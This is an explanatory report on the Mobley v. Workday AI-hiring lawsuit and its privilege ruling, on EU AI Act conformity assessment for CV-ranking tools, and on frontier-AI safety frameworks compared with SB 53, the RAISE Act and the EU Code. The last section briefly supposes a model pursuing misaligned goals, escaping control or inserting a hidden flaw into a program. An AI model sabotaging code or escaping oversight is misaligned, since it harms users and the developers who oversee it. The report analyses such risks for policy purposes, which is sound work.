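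In May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to receive notice of the case and join it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that courts look more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Workday argued that its customers were responsible for any discrimination. Judge Lin answered that differences between employers did not defeat the claim if statistics could prove the net effect of a single policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. More than 15,000 people have since joined the case.

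The 2026 rulings have mostly decided which claims may continue:

- In March, Judge Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed and gave the plaintiffs a chance to repair some disability and state-law claims, as Mealey's' *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports.
- On 22 June, she let claims under California law go ahead because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the tools treat signs of illness, such as medical leave, as stand-ins for disability. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she rejected a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because she had not given permission to add them.
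- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling on the age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

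### Which of Workday's tests are public

The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight rates how well an application fits the job, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore.

The published results do not cover Candidate Skills Match. HiredScore's 2024 audit compared grades by gender and ethnicity, and Workday's later analysis examined its own New York applicants. Mobley sued a year before HiredScore commissioned its audit and before Workday owned HiredScore. Even a flawless audit of HiredScore's tool would therefore provide little evidence about the rejections in Mobley's original complaint.

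In court, Workday claimed no privilege over a 2023 audit of Spotlight that an outside consultant performed under Local Law 144, according to *Why the May 29 Workday Ruling Should Change How HR Teams Pick* (Gafni, 2026), a post on a vendor's blog. But the company refused to hand over the bias testing that its lawyers had directed.

### The privilege order

The plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to produce the data, code and results of that testing. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused. She agreed that the material was relevant but held that attorney-client privilege protected it.

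The privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It does not normally cover the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs argued that test data and software code fell outside it. The judge distinguished ordinary facts from data that Workday's lawyers had selected to advise the company. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that disclosing this selection could reveal how the lawyers were thinking about the case. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the tests for legal advice, and had not submitted the tests to a regulator.

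The plaintiffs replied that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". They also pointed out that Workday had shared 2023 Spotlight data with an outside auditor and had not kept its 2023 and 2024 audit data. Judge Beeler ruled that Workday had not lost the privilege just by mentioning, outside the lawsuit, that the testing existed. Judge Lin upheld Judge Beeler's order on 24 June, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers.

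The plaintiffs could in principle run their own tests on raw applicant records, which the privilege does not cover. But Judge Beeler also held that Workday lacks legal control over its customers' records, because its contracts do not entitle it to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs must therefore seek the records from the employers, some of which, Maatman and colleagues note, had told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce workforce reports that it files with federal agencies, since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. The standard federal report, however, counts employees by race and sex, not age.

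Data on age has been especially hard to find. When the plaintiffs asked in 2025 for the group-membership data behind Workday's bias evaluations, the company told the court that "no such data exists" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, District Court, N.D. California, 2025). The request concerned particular models, so the answer may be consistent with the testing Workday later described, but it does not explain how the company compared groups. According to Workday's November filing, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

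The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly responsible for the delay. Judge Lin noted in a January 2026 order (available on Justia) that they had never filed the arguments on bias testing that Judge Beeler requested in May 2025.

Workday argues that the plaintiffs' sworn statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features did not cause rejections. The plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because employers had turned them down, so their outcomes would look much the same whether or not the tools were biased. A useful comparison would include applicants who succeeded.

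### Whether privilege encourages honest testing

A serious argument for the privilege is that companies might not test for bias if opponents could obtain every result and use it against them. Confidentiality lets a lawyer ask for the test most likely to expose a problem, so the company can fix the tool before it affects more applicants. New York's experience gives this argument some support, since several auditors there said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

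But companies have reasons to test even without confidentiality. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers that if they don't keep data on adverse impact, a court or agency may infer that adverse impact occurred. Lawyers who recommend privileged testing offer no figures on how much testing would stop without the privilege, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

Even if the privilege does lead to more testing, outsiders learn very little from a vendor's statement that it tests for bias unless the vendor also discloses the results. A vendor can truthfully make that statement whether its tests went well or badly.

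Courts have a partial safeguard against juries hearing only a company's favorable results. According to Houston Harbaugh, Judge Beeler rejected the waiver argument because Workday had not argued in the lawsuit that its tools were unbiased. If the company used favorable results to defend itself at trial, it would risk having to disclose the data behind them. This safeguard doesn't protect a customer who reads the fact sheet before buying the software.

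Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged testing separate from testing for regulators. This is sensible legal advice, but it would also let a less scrupulous company test samples privately until one passed, then give that sample to its outside auditor. If a biased tool passes on 30% of samples, there is an 83% chance that it passes on at least one of five independent samples. Nothing in the record suggests that Workday did this, but an outsider who sees only the final audit could not tell whether any company had.

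### Who bears the cost of a missing test

In the DNA cases, the prosecution relied on the laboratory's testing and had to persuade a judge that the result was reliable. Defendants could compare the validated range with the samples in their own cases, and in *Ortiz* and *Johnston* the gap between the two counted against the prosecution, whether or not the software was right about those samples.

In *Mobley*, it is mainly Workday's customers who rely on its account of its testing, and the company has not asked the court to treat that testing as proof. The applicants have to show a disparity before Workday has to justify anything, so the missing age data counts against them. Workday already cites the missing data as a reason to break up the collective. Its tools may treat older applicants fairly, but neither the published audits nor the evidence the plaintiffs have obtained includes the comparison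 that would show whether they do. The most promising source for that comparison is the employers' records, which the plaintiffs would have to collect from hundreds of companies.

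## EU AI Act conformity assessment compared with other certificates

Under the EU AI Act, a vendor will have to assemble evidence about a hiring tool before selling it in Europe and keep that evidence for ten years. By contrast, the applicants suing Workday have had to look for evidence about its tools years after employers turned them down. The Act's requirements go well beyond those of a New York bias audit or a management-system certificate, but in most cases only the vendor will have checked that the tool meets them.

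### When the rules start

Hiring vendors do not have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act.

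A tool already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a vendor that sold its first license in November 2027 could sell more in 2029 without any assessment. Tools intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. An employer comparing two tools in 2029 may find a CE mark on only one, although both are legal. A vendor that advertises compliance with the high-risk rules today can mean at most that it has prepared early.

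### From classification to the CE mark

A vendor whose software ranks CVs for employers in Germany must first classify the software under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended for recruitment, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

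The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only converts CVs to a common format. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and predicting how well each candidate would perform is profiling. A vendor that relies on the exception must document its reasons and register the system. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission issued draft guidelines on classification around the time the Omnibus became law.

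The EU classification depends mainly on the purpose the vendor states, so every employer that uses the CV ranker for hiring would be using a high-risk system. New York's rules depend instead on how much weight each employer gives a tool's output.

The vendor then has to meet these requirements:

- Risk management (Article 9). The vendor identifies foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduces them. An employer might, for example, automatically reject the bottom half of a ranking that the vendor meant only as a reading order. The vendor must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which Maryland's DNA laboratory had not done.
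- Data (Article 10). The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place and setting of use. The vendor must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. That law covers age and disability, so a vendor could hardly defend a test limited to sex and ethnicity.
- Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12). A technical file describes the tool's design, training, tests and changes, and the tool automatically records events while in use.
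- Instructions and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14). Employers must be able to interpret the ranking, disregard it and guard against relying on it too much.
- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The vendor must reach an "appropriate" level of each and declare its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no number.
- Quality management (Article 17). The vendor needs written procedures for such things as design, testing, data handling, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

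To assess conformity, the vendor checks that its quality-management system satisfies Article 17, that the technical file shows the tool meets the other requirements, and that the design process and monitoring plan match the file. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark (digitally, for software) and registers the tool in a public EU database.

The database entry will include the declaration and the instructions for use, but not the technical file. The instructions need to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". An applicant in New York can read a tool's impact ratios and little else, while an applicant in Berlin may be able to read about its purpose and limits but find no selection rates.

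### Why hiring vendors assess themselves

For some products, EU law requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization authorized by a member state. According to the Omnibus, among the Act's listed high-risk uses, notified bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems. Even a biometric vendor can assess its own system if it has fully applied the official standards for all the requirements. A CV ranker never needs a notified body under these rules. A video-interview product that sorts applicants by biometric traits might need one, and one that infers their emotions may be illegal, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces.

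Specialists have also been wrong about who assesses hiring systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists them among the systems that notified bodies are responsible for evaluating through external audits. A buyer who believed this would assume that every hiring tool with a CE mark had passed an external audit. Buyers can check the mark for a notified body's identification number, which follows it if one took part in the assessment.

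The legislators explained in the original Act's recitals that they chose self-assessment, and limited the role of outside certifiers at first, because those certifiers have little experience with AI. Vendors also risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). This deters violations far more strongly than New York's daily fines, but only if someone reviews the vendors' files more closely than New York's enforcement department reviewed the audits there.

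Self-assessment also limits what a buyer can learn from the mark. A vendor that finds a fault will normally fix it or revise the paperwork before signing. Selling a new high-risk tool without the mark will be illegal, so every such tool sold lawfully will have one, and the mark cannot help an employer choose between them.

The documentation behind two marks may also differ in depth. The European Parliament and Council now let small and mid-sized companies document their systems on a simplified form. They also extended a simplified option for quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. These companies must still provide the level of protection the Act requires, but an employer buying from a start-up should ask for the test results.

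### How far the presumption of conformity reaches

The AI Act's requirements use words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative", which give an engineer little to work with. The Commission has therefore asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards that turn the requirements into technical steps. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how these standards are made, that it reviews each one before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, a system that follows it is presumed to conform. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities "to disprove conformity".

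The presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that the standard covers, as the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* makes clear. A vendor that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption about its training data. Authorities can also rebut the presumption with evidence, for instance by testing the tool. In a self-assessment, the vendor itself decides whether it has followed the standard.

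The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Of the main standards, only EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), on quality management, is ready. It was published in July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the Act. A Commission decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, lists two standards as still under development: prEN 18228, on risk management, and prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

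A vendor can therefore gain a presumption of conformity today for how it manages quality, but not for whether its CV ranker is accurate or its data representative. Even the quality management presumption could be challenged, because Article 40 of the Act attaches the presumption to the requirements for the system itself, in the articles up to 15, while quality management is in Article 17. The authorities evidently intend the presumption to cover quality management, since the Omnibus refers to a presumption for both groups of requirements and the Commission has cited the standard, but a court could read Article 40 more narrowly.

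The remaining standards are unlikely to contain a European four-fifths rule. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, says standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It expects them instead to set criteria for choosing a metric and to require vendors to show that their choice is suitable. If those criteria are loose, a vendor could report how often its ranking agrees with past recruiters, call that accuracy, and reproduce their prejudices while benefiting from a legal presumption of conformity. The paper warns against requirements that are too abstract or open, a flaw found in the American DNA standard.

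### What a New York audit could contribute

The table shows how much of a competent Local Law 144 audit of the same ranker the vendor could reuse in the European file.

| Requirement of the Act | Reusable from a New York audit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Low ratios, as warnings of possible discrimination by sex or ethnicity | Other groups and rights, misuse, measures to reduce risk, thresholds set in advance |
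| Data | Selection or scoring rates by group, and the number of applicants whose group is unknown | Examination of the training data, evidence that the data suit European applicants, age and disability |
| Documentation and logs | The report, as the record of one test | Design, training, earlier versions, event logs |
| Instructions and human oversight | Almost nothing | Guidance for employers, and evidence that people can question and override the ranking |
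| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nothing | Evidence that scores predict job performance, tests with faulty or hostile input |
| Quality management | The routine of a yearly audit | Procedures for design, suppliers, changes and incidents |
| Monitoring after sale | Each new year's ratios | Continuous data from use, reports of serious incidents |

The ratios are the most useful part of the New York audit for a vendor preparing its European file. Article 10 requires the vendor to look for bias but does not prescribe a calculation, and selection rates by group are an obvious place to start. If the New York audit showed a poor ratio for women, the vendor would have to include it in the European file as a foreseeable risk.

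A good ratio is harder to reuse, because New York's categories come from American workforce reporting, which classifies people with origins in Europe, the Middle East or North Africa as white. Suppose the German employer's ranker selects 25 of 100 applicants of Turkish origin and 450 of 900 other white applicants. The ratio between these groups is 0.50. A New York audit would record a single white group with 475 of 1,000 selected, so it would not show the disparity. The EU AI Act presumes that a vendor has met its requirement on local conditions if the data reflect the setting where the tool will be used, and a sample of American applicants would not qualify.

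The vendor may also be unable to repeat the New York procedure in Europe. Ethnicity, like religion and health, is a special category of data, and companies need a specific legal ground to process it. The Act provides a ground for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered vendors of high-risk systems, and in July the European Parliament and Council extended it to also cover employers that use them. A company relying on this ground must show that other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. It may not pass the sensitive data to other parties, and it must delete the data by the time it has corrected the bias, or sooner in some cases.

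On its face, the ban on passing data to others rules out pooling ethnicity records from several employers, and it may also prevent the company from giving them to an outside auditor, as New York's law requires. The duty to delete protects applicants' privacy, but it could leave a later claimant without the records needed to repeat the test. Age and sex are not special categories, so a European vendor could more easily supply the comparison missing from the Workday case than the ethnic comparisons New York requires.

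### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could contribute

Before issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a certification body checks whether a company has set objectives, assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed its own procedures. A certified vendor has at least had an outside review of its processes, which the EU AI Act does not require of hiring vendors. That review does not determine whether a given CV ranker is accurate or fair.

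The main mismatch is in whose risks count. The JRC researchers found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organizations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a ranker wrongly rejects 500 disabled applicants a year. The vendor estimates a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €1 million, an expected loss of €10,000. Fixing the ranker would cost €200,000, so a company that considers only its own objectives could reasonably accept the risk. Under Article 9, the vendor must consider the harm to the 500 applicants, however unlikely they are to sue, and reduce it through better design as far as technically feasible.

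The contrast is less sharp than this example suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a certification body checks whether it has applied them. A conscientious vendor may have set criteria as strict as the Act's, but a customer would have to read them to find out.

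| What a certified vendor may already have | Use under the Act | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, training and document control | A large part of the quality-management system | A strategy for complying with the Act, reporting to authorities |
| Risk and impact assessments | A first list of risks | Risks to applicants' rights from this tool, judged by the Act's criteria |
| Procedures for managing data | Part of data governance | Tests of this tool's data for bias and representativeness |
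| Audits of its processes | Evidence that staff follow the procedures | Results on the tool's accuracy, robustness and human oversight |

European officials have said that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute for the EU AI Act's conformity assessment. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act's quality-management system. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade-union publication, reports that in 2024 the European standards committee cited the European context when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies.

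These judgments are based on comparing documents, so they show that a certified company could still fail to meet the Act's requirements, but not how often this happens.

EN 18286 could be misread in a similar way. A draft from October 2025, excerpted in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, and an annex describes how to consult affected people about their fundamental rights. This makes EN 18286 much closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but it is still a standard for managing a company. If a certification body confirms that a vendor follows it, a customer will have good evidence about the vendor's procedures but only indirect evidence about the ranker.

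### The case for reusing evidence

Companies can have good reasons to want one audit to serve several regimes. Suppose three regimes each require a test on applicant records. The records cost €60,000 to collect and clean, and each analysis costs another €20,000. Three separate projects would cost €240,000, while sharing the records would reduce the total to €120,000. The vendor could spend part of the savings on tests that none of the regimes requires. But a defect in the shared records, such as missing ages, would affect all three results.

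International standards contain plenty of material that can be reused for the Act. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements, and that European standards were planned for many of the gaps. The JRC brief likewise finds clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 worth borrowing, but considers the standard's objectives wrong for the Act.

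The 2025 draft of EN 18286 is designed with such overlap in mind. It does not require a vendor to run a separate quality-management system, and its annexes match its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. A certified vendor can use the annexes to find which procedures it already has and which it must write. Even where clauses match, the vendor still has to check that its procedure does what the European clause requires.

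The European Parliament and Council wrote several kinds of reuse into the Omnibus. Some organizations, mainly public bodies, that must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it may now include relevant parts of an assessment they made under data-protection law. A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit duties under the AI Act where the product legislation protects people at least as well.

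In each case, the old evidence replaces new work only on the point it covers. An impact ratio from a New York bias audit could be reused in the same way, as a documented result about sex and ethnicity among particular applicants.

### What a CE mark leaves open

The opposite mistake is to assume that passing the European assessment establishes compliance with other laws. A German employer that buys a CE-marked tool for ranking job applicants can still lose a discrimination case. The Act requires the vendor to look for bias and reduce it, but an employer whose use of the tool disadvantages older applicants must still justify that under discrimination law. The employer might cite the vendor's documentation as evidence of care, but it would not show that the employer needed to rank applicants this way for the job in question.

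The file could also help rejected applicants. Under the Omnibus, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI products, which must request it from the vendor or employer if necessary. The equality bodies also keep their existing powers to ask companies directly. Applicants gain no right of access themselves, but a regulator acting on their complaint might see the kind of test results that Workday has been able to withhold from the plaintiffs in California.

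Data-protection law also continues to apply in full. If the system processes personal data, the vendor's declaration of conformity must state that it complies with that law, but this statement does not bind a data-protection authority. The vendor also cannot guarantee that its customers will comply later. An employer might feed the ranker old applications that it should have deleted, or reject people automatically without the safeguards the law requires.

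Employers also have duties under the AI Act. They must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates they are using it. Any input data the employer controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. An employer that gives nobody the time or authority to overrule the tool's ranking breaks the Act, even if the vendor assessed the tool correctly.

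A tool also needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. If the German employer retrains the ranker to choose which existing staff to promote, the employer probably becomes the provider of a new high-risk system, with all a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such changes.

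A tool can also meet every requirement and still harm people. Under Article 82 of the Act, if a national authority finds that a compliant high-risk system nevertheless presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company responsible to remove that risk. A correct conformity assessment would then not entitle the vendor to keep selling the ranker unchanged.

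## Company safety frameworks compared with the laws on frontier AI

Developers of frontier models wrote most of their own safety requirements, whereas a hiring vendor that assesses its own tool under the EU AI Act works to requirements written by legislators. California now requires these developers to follow the safety policies they publish, New York is due to do the same from January 2027, and the EU imposes further duties. A developer can follow its own policy exactly and still break one of these laws.

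### From a named risk to a release decision

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. In the basic design, each severe risk has a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to become serious. If tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it, and sometimes before developing it further. Senior managers decide whether the evidence is good enough.

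OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has a High threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. A model can reach a threshold in one category but not in another. For example, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treats that coding model as High in biology but below High in self-improvement.

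Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is structured similarly, setting capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also criticizes the new governance section as thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

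Anthropic has moved furthest from the basic design. Its first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company rewrote this policy in February 2026, and the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is built around a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports covering all the company's deployed models. A group of trustees can request an outside review of these reports, and METR reviewed part of one in October.

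The wording of a threshold can decide whether a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds describes AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In version 3.0, this could mean doubling progress itself or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. Suppose progress is proportional to √(research effort × computing power). A model that doubled effective research effort, with computing power unchanged, would speed up progress by a factor of √2, or about 41%. It would reach the threshold if that meant doubling productivity, but fall well short if it meant doubling progress.

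### Which models and harms the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

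New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely adopts California's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, notes that California's SB 53 has also inspired a similar law in Illinois.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's duties but not under either state law. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. The Code names four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation) and requires developers to look for others.

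Companies and legislators also disagree about how large a harm must be to count as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion of property would fall short of that definition but would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53. OpenAI's cyber thresholds might still cover a model capable of such an attack, because they are based on capabilities rather than damage. But a model found to pose no risk of severe harm under OpenAI's definition could still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

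### Promises and levels of safety

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains its thresholds, safeguards and decision process, and to comply with it, but the law does not set a level of safety. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, for example by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the state's Attorney General write detailed rules.

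New York's law, as legislators passed it in 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act drops that ban and, like SB 53, relies on published frameworks.

The EU comes closer to setting a level of acceptable risk. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own policies contain. Under the Code of Practice, a developer defines its own risk tiers and may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The European Commission can disagree with that judgment, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

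Holding companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In 2024, before any of these laws applied, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and reported several lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the extra time produced better tests, which is plausible. Under SB 53, the same delay could have been a violation if the company's published framework had included the deadline, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out.

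Developers can also do more than any of these rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to order such a pause.

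### What developers report and who checks

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

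No California official routinely checks whether a developer has followed its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that supports stronger AI rules, predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report is more favorable. It argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, so a law that makes companies disclose evidence is a reasonable first step. But it also concludes that California needs stronger outside evaluation, so the two reports disagree more about whether SB 53 was a good place to start than about what it lacks.

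New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The amended Act also creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can issue rules. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Developers that follow the EU Code give the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model. The public may see only a summary. Developers must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. The AI Office can also test a model itself.

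On the seven points that determine whether a result carries over, the company frameworks and the laws compare as follows.

| | Company frameworks | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU duties and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | The company's most capable models | Models above 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's conduct under its framework | As in SB 53 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, as a rule |
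| Which harm | A few severe risks the company selects | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed conduct | As in SB 53 | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies |
| Measure and threshold | Capability thresholds the company sets | Compliance with the developer's own framework | As in SB 53 | Acceptable risk, by criteria the developer sets and the Commission can challenge |
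| Whose data | Mainly the company's tests | The developer's summaries | The developer's summaries | The developer's tests, usually some outside tests, and any by the AI Office |
| At what date | Before release and at intervals the company chooses | At release, with a yearly review of the framework | As in SB 53 | Throughout the model's life, with a report at release |
| Who is responsible | The company's management | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
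| What follows from failure | More safeguards or a delay, as the company decides | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to restrict or withdraw the model |

### A model judged below its threshold

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy. The version then in force set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for models able to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, so the policy did not require this explanation.

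The company acknowledged that this finding was weak, writing that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched the previous model, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable successor, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Readers therefore got much of what the policy would have required for a model above the threshold.

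The threshold result shows only whether the model could replace a junior researcher. It does not show whether Anthropic complied with the separate framework it publishes for SB 53. That framework covers sabotage and loss of control, and a model that could not do a junior researcher's whole job might still be able to insert a hidden flaw into a program. The sabotage report is better evidence on this. California would also want to know about risks from Anthropic's internal use of the model, which may begin months before release.

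The RAISE Act was not in force in February. If Anthropic releases a similar model in 2027, New York's new office will face the same questions. The office also will not be able to tell from the threshold result whether anything happened during testing that Anthropic should have reported within 72 hours.

In the EU, the developer has to judge that every systemic risk is acceptable. A result about automating research is no evidence about manipulation and very little about biological weapons, so Anthropic would need separate tests for those. The Commission could also ask whether the threshold was set correctly. Under the two state laws, a developer can set its own thresholds and change them later, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

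### Why companies keep two sets of documents

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. The company said this framework is for meeting SB 53 and other legal requirements. The Responsible Scaling Policy still states what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

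Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the framework published under SB 53 is a reasonable way to protect ambitious goals, because Anthropic might publish fewer of them if they all became legally binding. The drawback is that outsiders have to check which document contains a given promise. SB 53 requires developers to comply with the framework they publish under that law. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably need a different argument, such as that the company had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

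OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, when it introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions (OpenAI, 2026). The governance framework uses the EU Code's four risk categories, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

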